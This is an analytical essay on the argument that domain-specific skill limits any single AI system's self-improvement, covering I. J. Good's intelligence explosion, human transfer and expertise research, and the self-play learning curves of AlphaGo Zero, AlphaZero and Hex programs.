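# Domain-specific intelligence and the limits of a single agent's learning

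## The argument and what it would have to show

The argument from domain-specific intelligence is an objection to the idea that one AI system could keep making itself more intelligent without end. It starts from the observation that people acquire skill in particular fields, such as chess, surgery or number theory, and that a master of one field is usually a beginner in another. It then generalizes to the claim that what any single learner, including a machine, can learn will level off. Journalists, computer scientists and philosophers have defended parts of the argument, mostly in reply to forecasts of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically every intellectual task.

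The forecast goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that it would "unquestionably" follow. Good (1962) had already described how the process might begin. People would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educate it, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine.

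Good's loop depends on one skill, the design of machines, and it continues only if each round of improvement yields enough to drive the next. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this condition "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and treated the whole dispute as being about it.

Set out in full, the objection to Good has four premises and a conclusion.

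1. Cognitive skill belongs mostly to particular domains, so learning in one does little for the others.
2. Within any one domain, knowledge levels off.
3. The largest advances come from connecting domains.
4. Connecting domains takes many different learners, and a single agent cannot do the work of all of them.

Conclusion: no single agent's learning can compound without limit.

No single author seems to defend the whole argument. The journalist Timothy B. Lee comes closest. In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, written for Understanding AI in late 2023, he argues for domain-bound knowledge, for levelling off and for something near the conclusion, but he doesn't discuss connecting fields as part of his case. Other authors argue for the parts he leaves out, though sometimes they reach a very different forecast.

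A domain is a field of tasks that share knowledge and methods, though people disagree about its boundaries. Transfer is improvement on one task caused by learning another. It is near when the tasks are alike (two card games) and far when they are not (chess and business strategy). A ceiling is a level that performance approaches but never passes, however long learning continues. Diminishing returns means that each further unit of effort adds less than the last, which can happen without a ceiling. Learning compounds when what a learner already knows helps it learn faster.

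### Skill that stays in its field

Lee's version of the first premise is that knowledge, unlike computing power, isn't fungible. The same chips can work on any problem, but an AI system that has absorbed French literature is no better placed to design a rocket. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, reaches a similar conclusion from engineering. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, he argues that every design is a trade-off, so a mind built to do everything will lose to specialists at each thing it does.

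The most recent version of the argument comes from Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that evolution tuned people for a narrow band of tasks, and that people feel general only because they can't see what they are missing. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is good at chess by human standards but poor compared with an ordinary chess program. (Yann LeCun, one of the co-authors, has argued about this publicly with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who thinks brains are extremely general.) The paper also relies on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no single learning method is best for every problem. The theorem seems to prove less than they want, because it covers every possible problem, and the problems anyone cares about are a tiny, structured fraction of those. A method could be very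 good across all of science and engineering and still satisfy the theorem if it did very badly on random noise.

For the conclusion to follow, the premise has to cover ways of learning as well as things learned. Knowing French literature will not help with rocketry, but a better way of extracting knowledge from documents would help with both, and Lee himself expects coming models to learn more from fewer documents. The premise also has to rule out a machine that combines many specialized systems. The computer scientist Edward Felten made this point against Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Playing center field in baseball takes several separate skills, such as running, throwing and hitting, but every major-league center fielder is better than Felten at each of them and is therefore better at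 the position.

Even a strong form of the premise does not rule out all of Good's loop. If skill stays in its field, a system could still become superhuman at designing AI systems while remaining mediocre at medicine. Goldfeder and colleagues want superhuman specialists, and they see specialisation as the way AI surpasses people. To argue that the loop would stop, a defender of the argument has to add that designing machines draws on many fields at once (chips, mathematics, manufacturing, energy) and that the designer will lack knowledge in most of them.

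### Two ways of levelling off

Lee supports the second premise with the example of a physics student. She learns fast while she reads what Newton, Maxwell and Einstein discovered, and by her twentieth textbook she has reached the frontier of the subject. Another 180 textbooks would teach her almost nothing. He expects AI systems to plateau around human level on many tasks for the same reason, once they have learned what people know.

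In the example, reading has a ceiling because the books contain a fixed amount of physics. Research has no obvious ceiling. The student goes on to make discoveries of her own, and her understanding keeps advancing, but much more slowly. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) compares this slower progress to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. He cites drug research, where a billion dollars (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. That is a severe case of diminishing returns, but it isn't evidence that there is nothing left to discover.

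Two invented learning curves show the difference precisely. Let n be the units of practice, with both learners scoring 40 at n = 1. The capped learner scores 100 − 60/√n. The uncapped learner scores 40 + 10·log₂(n), gaining 10 points each time practice doubles.

| Units of practice (n) | Capped: 100 − 60/√n | Uncapped: 40 + 10·log₂(n) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 70 | 60 |
| 16 | 85 | 80 |
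| 100 | 94 | about 106 |
| 10,000 | 99.4 | about 173 |

Both learners gain less from each extra unit of practice than from the one before. The uncapped learner gains 20 points going from 1 unit to 4, but it needs 12 more units, from 4 to 16, to gain another 20. Only the capped learner has a limit, which keeps it from ever scoring 100. The uncapped learner will pass any score if it practises for long enough.

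Early results are a poor guide to which curve a learner is on. The capped learner is ahead up to about 30 units of practice, so someone who saw only those results might well pick the wrong curve. A better test is to keep multiplying the practice by the same factor and compare the gains. With each fourfold increase, the capped learner gains 30 points, then 15, then 7.5, while the uncapped learner gains 20 every time.

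So far, computer chess looks like the uncapped curve. In a 2018 post on the same Princeton blog, Felten plotted the strength of chess programs in Elo points, a scale on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Over more than thirty years, strength rose in nearly a straight line while the computing power behind it grew exponentially. Felten offers this as a reason to doubt Good's "unquestionably", because if machine design is like chess, much cleverer designers will produce only slightly better designs. The line also continued past the level of the best human players. Lee gives ratings of 3545 for the program Stockfish and 2839 for Carlsen.

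How fast a score rises depends on how fast practice accumulates. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year. They multiply the yearly gains in hardware (1.5 times), spending (2.5 times) and algorithmic efficiency (3 times), then round down. If practice grew at that rate, the capped learner would reach 94 after two years and 99.4 after four. The uncapped learner would gain about 33 points every year for as long as the growth lasted. Whether AI systems can speed up that growth themselves is a separate question that belongs with the evidence on AI research done by AI.

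So the second premise has to establish the capped shape for machine design in particular. Kelly's version reveals a further gap. He holds that every dimension of intelligence is finite, as temperature and speed are, but also that there may be hundreds of dimensions and that people will invent modes of thinking that exist nowhere in biology. A sum of finite things can grow forever if someone keeps adding to the list, so the premise also needs the claim that new domains run out or open up only slowly.

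### Connecting fields, and who does it

The third premise has the fewest defenders in this debate. Kelly holds a version of it when he suggests that some of the hardest problems in business and science will need a newly invented way of thinking combined with our own. Later sections cover the main evidence for it, which comes from the history of technology and from counts of papers and patents.

For the premise to hold, advances from connecting fields must be large compared with those from going deeper into one. If they are, that alone would support Good more than his critics. Ten fields can be paired in 45 ways and a hundred in 4,950, so a learner with ten times as many fields has 110 times as many pairs to try. People rarely master more than two or three fields in a lifetime. If the best discoveries come from connecting fields, a single system that had read deeply in all of them would be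 in an excellent position to find them.

The argument therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise. Its clearest advocates are Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), who write in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that the idea of one titanic mind bootstrapping itself is "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier jumps in intelligence came from new forms of social life rather than better individual brains. On their account, language let knowledge build up across generations without anyone having to rediscover all of it. Writing and bureaucracy went further, because a system of grain accounts could work even though the Sumerian scribe who kept them did not understand what it did for the economy. An online essay, *Limits to Learning*, draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work to ask whether humans ever really passed the limits of intelligence that crows, dolphins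 and octopuses seem to share.

This is good evidence about people. Applying it to machines requires showing that one agent fails at the work for some reason other than the limits of a human lifespan and memory. It also requires a definition of "one agent", which is hard to settle. Evans and colleagues describe agents that copy themselves, give subtasks to the copies and recombine the results, and such a system could be counted as one learner or as a hundred. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, thinks the count hardly matters. Its *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which answers an essay by the AI researcher François Chollet, treats a hundred agents and a single agency as much the same thing if the whole pursues goals coherently.

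If copies count as many agents, the conclusion may well be true and still leave Good's forecast largely intact, with many agents in place of one machine. Evans and colleagues reject the idea of a single self-improving mind but still expect an intelligence explosion, made up of billions of people and even more AI agents.

### Three meanings of "limit"

"Without limit" in the conclusion can mean three things, and they differ enormously in how much they claim.

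The weakest reading is that intelligence will not become infinite, which hardly anyone disputes. Felten, in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, knows of no theoretical basis for expecting growth that reaches infinity. Thorstad recalls a famous 1960 model on which the world's population would become infinite by 2026. It is now 2026, and the population is about eight billion. Genewein and colleagues, who take superintelligence very seriously, also expect friction to bend any such curve into an S-shape long before infinity, and they say that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent. Marcus Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), notes that his formal theory contains a maximally intelligent agent, and that even this does not necessarily put an upper bound on intelligence. But whether there is a bound matters little here because, as Felten says in answer to Kelly, a superintelligence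 only has to outperform us, not be unlimited.

A stronger reading is that intelligence will not grow rapidly. This is Thorstad's position, though he argues only that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect an explosion, not that one is physically impossible. At 2% growth a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, compared with twenty years if it doubled every two years. Diminishing returns are enough to support this reading, even if intelligence has no ceiling. So is the slowness of finding things out. Lee points out that Edison tried 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb, and no amount of thought would have spared him the testing. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2026) adds that much know-how is never written down. Delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union, it says, had to visit Henry Ford's factories because no blueprint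 contained what they wanted. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* made Good's idea famous, told Lee in an interview that a smarter designer can choose designs that are robust to what it doesn't know, and so need less testing. That would shorten the trial and error but probably not eliminate it.

The strongest reading is that no system will get far beyond human level. Kelly asks what evidence there is that the limit isn't us. A ceiling in the learning curve doesn't settle this, because 100 on the capped curve could be just above the best human or far above. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, describe two kinds of task on which no system could do much better than humans. Some are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, and others are so hard that nothing could do them well, like forecasting the weather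 on a given day next month. They find provable ceilings of the second kind in some domains, but have no doubt that many others leave ample room to surpass humans. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion, finding real limits to prediction but still a good deal of room for AI to improve on human intelligence. Although Lee talks about plateaus, he thinks it entirely possible that AI will eventually surpass people at almost every cognitive task.

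"Far beyond" can mean different things. Genewein and colleagues would call a system superintelligent if it outdid large organisations of people. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Thorstad quotes, had in mind a machine as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. Someone could reasonably expect AI to meet the first standard but not the second.

The remaining dispute, then, is over whether growth would be rapid and whether it would go far beyond human level, and answering one question does not settle the other. Suppose the best human scores 90. If practice grows tenfold a year, the capped learner overtakes that person in under two years but never gets more than 10 points ahead. If practice only doubles each year, the uncapped learner needs five years to draw level, but after twenty it scores 240.

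## Human experts: how far skill in one field carries to another

The argument's first premise, that cognitive skill is mostly specific to particular domains, began as an observation about people, and psychologists have been testing it for more than a century. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two tasks share elements. Most later work on transfer either supports that idea or looks for exceptions to it. Some of the best evidence comes from chess, where ratings measure each player's skill fairly precisely.

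### What a chess master remembers

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied how chess masters differ from weaker players. Masters seemed to consider about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, but better ones. The striking difference was in memory. After looking at a position for five seconds, masters could rebuild it almost perfectly.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated this test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each player looked for five seconds at a position of 24 to 26 pieces from the middle of a real game, then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, playing strength made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. Simon and Chase (1973)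 put the score on random boards at three or four pieces for everyone from master to novice.

Their explanation is that short-term memory holds only a handful of items, but a familiar pattern of pieces can count as one item. They called these patterns chunks and worked out where each one began and ended by timing the players on videotape. Pieces that a player put down within two seconds of each other were usually connected, for example by defending each other or standing on adjacent squares. After a longer pause, the next piece was connected to the last one about as often as chance would predict. The master's first chunk in a middle-game position averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks were stock formations that any serious player has seen many times, such as a chain of pawns or a castled king.

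Chase and Simon expected everyone to recall about the same number of chunks, with the master's being larger, but the master also recalled more of them (7.7 against the beginner's 5.3). They also tested only three players, a very small sample. The main result has held up, with one correction. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*, a 1996 meta-analysis by Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon found that experts keep a slight but robust advantage even on random boards, probably because a few familiar patterns turn up by accident when pieces are scattered. A master is usually estimated to store some 50,000 patterns. Recall gets worse if the position is a mirror image of a normal one, so the patterns seem to include which squares the pieces are on.

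So years of practice gave the master a large vocabulary of chess positions, not a better memory. This is good evidence for the premise as it applies to learned content, but it doesn't show how quickly a chess master would learn something other than chess.

*Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) collects many studies of other professions with similar results. Radiologists, who search images for a living, were no better than anyone else at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Neurologists did poorly when diagnosing heart patients. Surgeons' years of practice did not predict their scores on a virtual-reality simulator of keyhole surgery. This last result is weaker than it sounds, because the simulator may not be much like surgery. Kilov also cites a trial in which simulator scores poorly predicted performance on real patients.

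Kilov thinks high standards make expertise narrow. Magnus Carlsen could beat Kilov after any opening, but only some openings would work against a player as strong as Carlsen. As the opposition improves, fewer responses are good enough, and finding them takes more specialized knowledge. If that's right, the premise should hold more strongly near the top of a field than in the middle.

### The general and the tumour

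Even if skills don't carry over from one field to another, ideas might. Gick and Holyoak (1980) tested this in *Analogical Problem Solving* with a medical puzzle. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour will also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays will harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

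Some of the students had first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. All the roads to it are mined, and the mines will explode under a large force but not under a small group. The general therefore splits up his army and sends each group down a different road so that they all arrive together. The table gives the share of students who then found the converging-rays solution, including partial answers.

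| What the students had | Share who found the solution |
| --- | --- |
| No story | 8% |
| Fortress story, with a hint to use it | 76% |
| A less similar story about a parade, with a hint | 49% |
| Fortress story memorized among three stories, no hint | 20% |
| The same three stories, with a hint | 92% |
| Fortress story memorized alone, no hint | 41% |

Both groups remembered the fortress story about equally well, but one group also got a hint, which was only that one of the stories might help. Three of the fifteen students without the hint (20%) found the solution, and Gick and Holyoak suspect that only one of the three had really noticed the connection. Eleven of the twelve students with the hint (92%) found the solution. Among students who had memorized the fortress story alone, the share who found it rose from 41% to 76% once they were told to use the story.

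These groups were small, but the pattern seems reliable. In Pedone et al.'s (2001) summary of the early experiments, about 10% of participants solved the problem with no story, about 30% with a story but no hint, and roughly another 50% after the hint. Bauernschmidt also replicated the effect of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that novices often use earlier examples from the same field, such as statistics or programming, but do so much less often when the two problems come from different fields and look different on the surface.

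Using an analogy therefore seems to involve two steps, noticing it and applying it. People mostly fail at noticing, but applying can be hard too. Kilov describes an experiment in which students learned to solve a problem about planting a garden, then met problems with the same mathematical structure about a marching band and packets of cookies. Even when the experimenters told them exactly which numbers matched, only 50–68% succeeded.

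This evidence only partly supports the larger argument. Most students missed a connection between two things they had read within about an hour, which supports the idea that connecting fields is difficult. The prompt in these experiments also came from another person, which fits the fourth premise, that connecting domains takes more than one learner. But the prompt contained no information about the answer. A student in the habit of asking "have I read anything that might help here?" could have supplied it alone, and so could any system that routinely checks a new problem against everything it has stored. The obstacle looks more like a weakness in how people search their memories than a reason one mind can't connect domains.

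### Training one ability to improve another

A mental exercise that strengthened memory or reasoning in general would help with any task that relies on them. Companies sell brain-training programs on this promise, and others have made similar claims for chess lessons, music lessons and video games. Hundreds of experiments have tested these claims.

Researchers usually report the result as an effect size, which is the trained group's improvement minus the control group's, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. An effect of 0.3 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, combined fourteen meta-analyses covering almost 22,000 participants. To allow for the placebo effect of being in a study and expecting to improve, they kept only studies with active control groups, in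 which the untrained participants also did something engaging and mentally demanding. They also corrected for publication bias, since journals are more likely to publish positive results. Gobet and Sala, in *Cognitive training*, give the corresponding figures for far transfer.

| Type of transfer | Before corrections | After both corrections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near: memory training on other memory tasks | 0.30 | 0.19 |
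| Far: range across types of training | 0.04 to 0.19 | −0.03 to 0.02 |

Far transfer here means improvement in areas such as reasoning, language or school subjects. The types of training include working-memory exercises (holding several items in mind while doing something with them), video games, music and chess. Near transfer shrinks but remains, while far transfer disappears, and the differences between types of training were no larger than chance would produce. *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed* (Aksayli, Sala and Gobet) found the same for one well-known commercial program, with near-zero far transfer across 50 studies. *Working memory training in typically developing children* (Sala and Gobet) found that children's gains on memory tasks were proportional to how closely the test resembled the training, roughly as Thorndike and Woodworth would have predicted.

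The estimate of zero may not be final. For chess, Gobet and Sala acknowledge that very few studies had active control groups. For music, a reply titled *Near and far transfer: Is music special?* argues that the original analysis left out near-transfer results for some groups but not others, and finds a significant effect after reanalyzing the same data. It's also unclear how much active control groups help. Across 42 studies that had both active and ordinary control groups, the two kinds performed about equally well. This may be because placebo effects are tiny in these studies or because active controls capture them poorly.

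The individual experiments are also small. A typical study has about 20 people per group, and Sala and colleagues calculate that it would need around 175 to detect an effect of 0.3 reliably. Pooling the studies largely solves this problem, though, and a large far-transfer effect would have been hard to miss. It seems fairly safe to say that a short course in chess or memory exercises doesn't make people noticeably better at unrelated things.

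### People who learn everything faster

Equally solid evidence on the other side shows that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests are as different as vocabulary, mental arithmetic and rotating shapes in the head. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported this in 1904, and it has become one of the most reliable findings in psychology. A single statistical dimension, the general factor or *g*, accounts for much of the correlation. AI models' test scores also show a common factor.

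The general factor also predicts how well people learn new jobs. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, who studied hiring, pooled 85 years of research and put the correlation between general mental ability and success in job training at 0.56. Later researchers have argued that corrections of the kind behind such figures were too generous, so the real number may be a good deal lower. Success at the end of a course is also only a rough measure of how fast somebody learned. But the correlation is clearly positive, and it holds for jobs that have little in common with each other or with the tests. (Schmidt also helped develop the statistical method that Sala and colleagues used to find no far transfer.)

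Psychologists have at least three competing accounts of what the general factor is. Spearman thought a single underlying ability affects performance on every test. If that ability correlates 0.7 with each of two tests, and nothing else connects them, the tests will correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

Godfrey Thomson, one of Spearman's critics, offered an account that doesn't require such an ability. Each test may draw on many small processes, some of which it shares with other tests. Suppose there are 100 independent, equally important processes and each test uses 50 of them at random. Two tests will share about 25, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50 = 0.5. That is practically the same number, so we can't tell from the correlation alone who is right. In a modern version by Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway, the processes that overlap most are those that control attention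 and hold information in mind.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third account in 2006, in which abilities start out separate and strengthen each other as a child develops. A child with a good vocabulary finds reading easier, reads more, and picks up knowledge that makes it easier to reason about new things. By adulthood all the scores correlate, even though they had no common cause at the beginning.

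These accounts have different consequences for the argument about AI because only mutual reinforcement makes the general factor a product of transfer. That is hard, though perhaps not impossible, to reconcile with the training results. Training courses are short, and Sala and colleagues used scores from immediately after the training because too few studies had followed people for longer. Effects that take ten years to build up would not appear in such data. Years of schooling do seem to raise IQ scores, but researchers dispute whether they raise the general factor or only particular skills.

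The two bodies of evidence are compatible if what people learn stays in its domain but the rate at which they learn applies to every domain. Suppose one person gains 1 point for every hour of practice at anything, and another gains 1.5. After 100 hours of chess and 100 hours of accounting, the first person has 100 points in each and the second has 150 in each. The better chess player is also the better accountant, but another 100 hours of chess would not improve either person's accounting. Sala and colleagues similarly attribute excellence in several fields to higher cognitive ability and faster learning, with no need for transfer.

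In people, the first premise therefore holds for the content of learning but probably not for the ability to learn. A defender of the premise could reply that the ability to learn does not compound. Good's loop requires learning to raise the rate of further learning, and human training has had almost no detectable effect of that kind outside the field being trained. This seems to me the best use of the human evidence against Good.

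 It has a limit, though, because people can't redesign their own brains, whereas developers can and do change the learning methods of AI systems.

### Plateaus and new methods

The second premise, that knowledge within a domain levels off, also comes from human experience. Most people who practise a skill stop improving at some point. Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether these plateaus are real and whether learning eventually approaches a ceiling. A plateau is only a stretch without improvement, so it doesn't show whether someone is near the highest level they could reach.

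In *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps*, Gray and Lindstedt (2017) reanalyzed two classic studies of individual performance, looking for signs that people had left a plateau by inventing a new method. They found plateaus and dips followed by leaps. The dips make sense if a new method is worse at first. Someone who types quickly with two fingers will slow down when they switch to ten, and may need weeks to regain their old speed before passing it.

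Destefano and Gray, in *Where Should Researchers Look for Strategy Discoveries*, studied nine people playing Space Fortress, a video game that psychologists use to study complex skills. The average curve did not represent the progress of any of the nine. When people improve suddenly at different times, averaging their results produces a smooth improvement that no individual went through.

The capped learner from the previous section could pass its ceiling by changing methods. After 100 units of practice, it has 94 points and is barely improving. Suppose it now switches to a method that yields 150 − 90/√n points after n units of practice. Its score falls to 60 after the first unit but reaches 105 by the fourth, which is higher than the old method could ever take it. Although each method has a ceiling, the learner has an overall ceiling only if it runs out of better methods.

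Reaction time and memory limit any human player, and many plateaus presumably never end. Experts may also be bad at looking for alternatives. Kilov describes chess experiments in which players solved four puzzles with the same trick, then met a fifth where the trick worked but a better solution existed. Experts reused the trick, while less experienced players found the better solution. Expert accountants likewise had more trouble than novices applying a new tax law that replaced an old one. A plateau in human performance is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling in the task, because often the person has only stuck with a method that works.

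### Islands of expertise

Kilov uses much of this evidence to answer a paper by David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell (2025), *Large Language Models and Emergence*. They distinguish having many capabilities from being intelligent. As Kilov presents their view, intelligence means doing "more with less" by finding a compact idea and adapting it to many problems. Their main example is the inverse-square law, which describes gravity, electrostatics and sound with the same mathematics. A system that only accumulates specialized skills is doing "more with more", and they would call it a vast collection of calculators.

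Kilov replies that this standard would exclude most human experts. He describes expertise as an archipelago of isolated islands with only tenuous bridges between them. In his view, experts seem flexible because they have met so many cases that what looks new to an observer is familiar to them. His example is Garry Kasparov, who beat one opponent 4–0 in ordinary chess but drew 3–3 with him a month later, when both players had computers to calculate tactics. Kilov concludes that Kasparov's advantage had come mainly from recognizing patterns and calculating quickly. The match suggests this, but six games against one opponent are weak evidence.

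His treatment of scientific genius is less convincing. He suggests that scientists who make one unifying discovery after another may be lucky, like the few people in a crowd of ten thousand who get at least fifteen heads in twenty coin tosses. (He puts their number at about ten, but it would be about 207, so luck could produce more apparent geniuses than he allows.) He cites work by Roberta Sinatra and colleagues, who found that a scientist's most influential paper is equally likely to come at any point in the sequence of their publications. But their model also gives each scientist a stable personal factor that raises or lowers the impact of everything they publish, so lasting differences between scientists still affect how good their best paper is.

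Krakauer and colleagues also have evidence that people can learn a new task from a few minutes of verbal instruction, while other primates need laborious training to reach a similar internal representation of it. That looks like a general ability to learn, and it's compatible with the brittleness of experts and with everything Kilov reports about what they know once they have learned a task.

Much of the disagreement is about whether to judge intelligence by what people do most of the time or by their most important achievements. Kilov accepts that the inverse-square law is a real case of an idea crossing domains, but says such cases are uncommon. Someone who thinks a few of these ideas account for much of the progress in science can agree that they are rare and still think he has left out what matters most.

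His own conclusion gives little support to sceptics about superintelligence. He argues that if narrow expertise counts as intelligence in people, then an AI system made of millions of specialized modules would also count as generally intelligent, and could far exceed human performance across countless domains. Such a system might be poor at discovering laws comparable to the inverse-square law, which would be consistent with the argument's third premise, and still be better than people at nearly all the work they currently do.

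## Go and chess programs: one learning method and the ceiling of a game

People bring years of experience to every new skill, so it is hard to tell how much of the skill they learned elsewhere. A game program can start from random play, and its developers can count every game it learns from. The best-known programs trained this way are AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in 2017.

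### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 board and try to surround territory. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 after learning partly from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a training loop with four steps.

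1. A neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move, plus an estimate of who will win, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).
2. A search procedure uses these numbers to look ahead. It runs 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds and returns most often to moves that lead to promising positions.
3. The program chooses a move according to how often the search visited it. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
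4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates come closer to the actual results. The new network then guides the search in later games.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 5%, but 1,000 of the 1,600 simulations go through that move because the positions after it look good. The network's target for the move is then 1,000/1,600, or about 63%, so training pushes the 5% upward. Training also compares the estimate v with the result z, using the error (z − v)². If the network estimated 0.6, the error is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56 if the player lost and (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the player won.

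The loop works because search finds better moves than the network would choose alone, so the network always has something to learn from. The finished program had an Elo rating of 5,185, but the same network without search had only 3,055.

DeepMind trained the program twice, the second time with a larger network. In the table, AlphaGo Lee is the version that beat Lee Sedol, and AlphaGo Master is a later one that beat top professionals 60–0 online.

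| | First run | Second run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training time | about 3 days | about 40 days |
| Games against itself | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Match result | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

The program improved smoothly, with the fastest gains at the beginning. In the first run, it went from random moves to surpassing AlphaGo Lee's rating of 3,739 in 36 hours. The second run lasted 40 days, and the program's final rating was about 1,450 points above AlphaGo Lee's. According to *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), each pass through the loop improved the program slightly.

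The program improved itself in a limited sense, since each better network produced better games for the next one to learn from. Good's intelligence explosion depends on this kind of feedback, but here the gains slowed over time instead of speeding up, so feedback alone is not enough for an explosion. Good also expected a machine to change its own learning method, which this program never did.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human experts' moves, but the self-taught program overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. The result is consistent with Timothy B. Lee's example of the physics student, since the first network imitated people while the self-taught program could make its own discoveries. The program rediscovered some things professionals already knew, such as standard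 corner sequences, but later came to prefer variations that nobody had known.

### One method and three separate players

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces can return to the board. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used the same algorithm and network design for Go, chess and shogi, with nearly identical settings. They had to describe each game's board and moves to the network, and they adjusted the amount of random exploration to the game's typical number of legal moves.

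| Game | Training time | Games against itself | 100-game match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | 60 wins, 40 losses against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

The champion programs Stockfish (chess) and Elmo (shogi) relied on decades of human work on their games. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish's rating after four hours of training and Elmo's in less than two, though it used 5,000 specialized chips to generate the games. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong.

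DeepMind used the same general learning method for all three games but trained a separate network for each, starting from random settings. Each network could play only its own game, so the chess network could not play shogi at all. As with people, the first premise holds for the system's knowledge but not for how it learns.

The experiment shows that transfer between the games was unnecessary. It leaves open whether chess practice would help with shogi, because nobody tested a network that had learned chess first. A machine containing all three networks would beat the best people at all three games without carrying anything over from one to another. But the games all have two players, complete information and a clear result, so succeeding at all three is a fairly modest kind of generality.

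### Perfect play

Go, chess and shogi each have a ceiling on how well they can be played. They involve no chance or hidden information, and every game must end, so in principle someone could work backwards from every possible final position and label each earlier one as a win, a draw or a loss with best play. A perfect player never makes a move that turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss, and further learning could not improve its results against a perfect opponent. The rules set this limit, rather than the learner or, as in forecasting, chance.

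Nobody has done this calculation for chess or full-sized Go. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, therefore studied Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. Hex can be played on a board of any size, and a program called MoHex already played perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and compared the snapshots in about 700 million games.

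The best results followed the same shape on every board. With very little computation, play was no better than random. Past a certain point, strength rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computation, which means that a program with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of the time. Strength then flattened out at the level of perfect play. Each step up in board size (from 8×8 to 9×9, for example) changed the curve in three ways:

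- A program needed 4 times as much computation before it improved on random play at all.
- It needed 7 times as much to play perfectly.
- The distance from random to perfect play grew by 500 points.

Neumann and Gros found similar growth for Connect Four and Pentago in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022).

A steady gain from each doubling is therefore weaker evidence of unlimited growth than it looks. A Hex program gains as steadily as the uncapped learner in the earlier example until it reaches the ceiling. Felten's nearly straight line for chess programs must eventually flatten too. Lee writes in Understanding AI that better algorithms and more computing power can always make chess software stronger. This is not strictly true, though the software may keep improving for a long time.

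The time needed to reach perfect play depends on the size of the game. Jones reached it on the 9×9 board in a little under three hours, using a single gaming graphics card. If the sevenfold rule continued to a 19×19 board, ten sizes larger, perfect play would need 7¹⁰, or about 280 million, times as much computation, which would take nearly 100,000 years on the same card. The rule may well fail so far beyond the boards Jones tested, but a ceiling can exist without having any practical effect.

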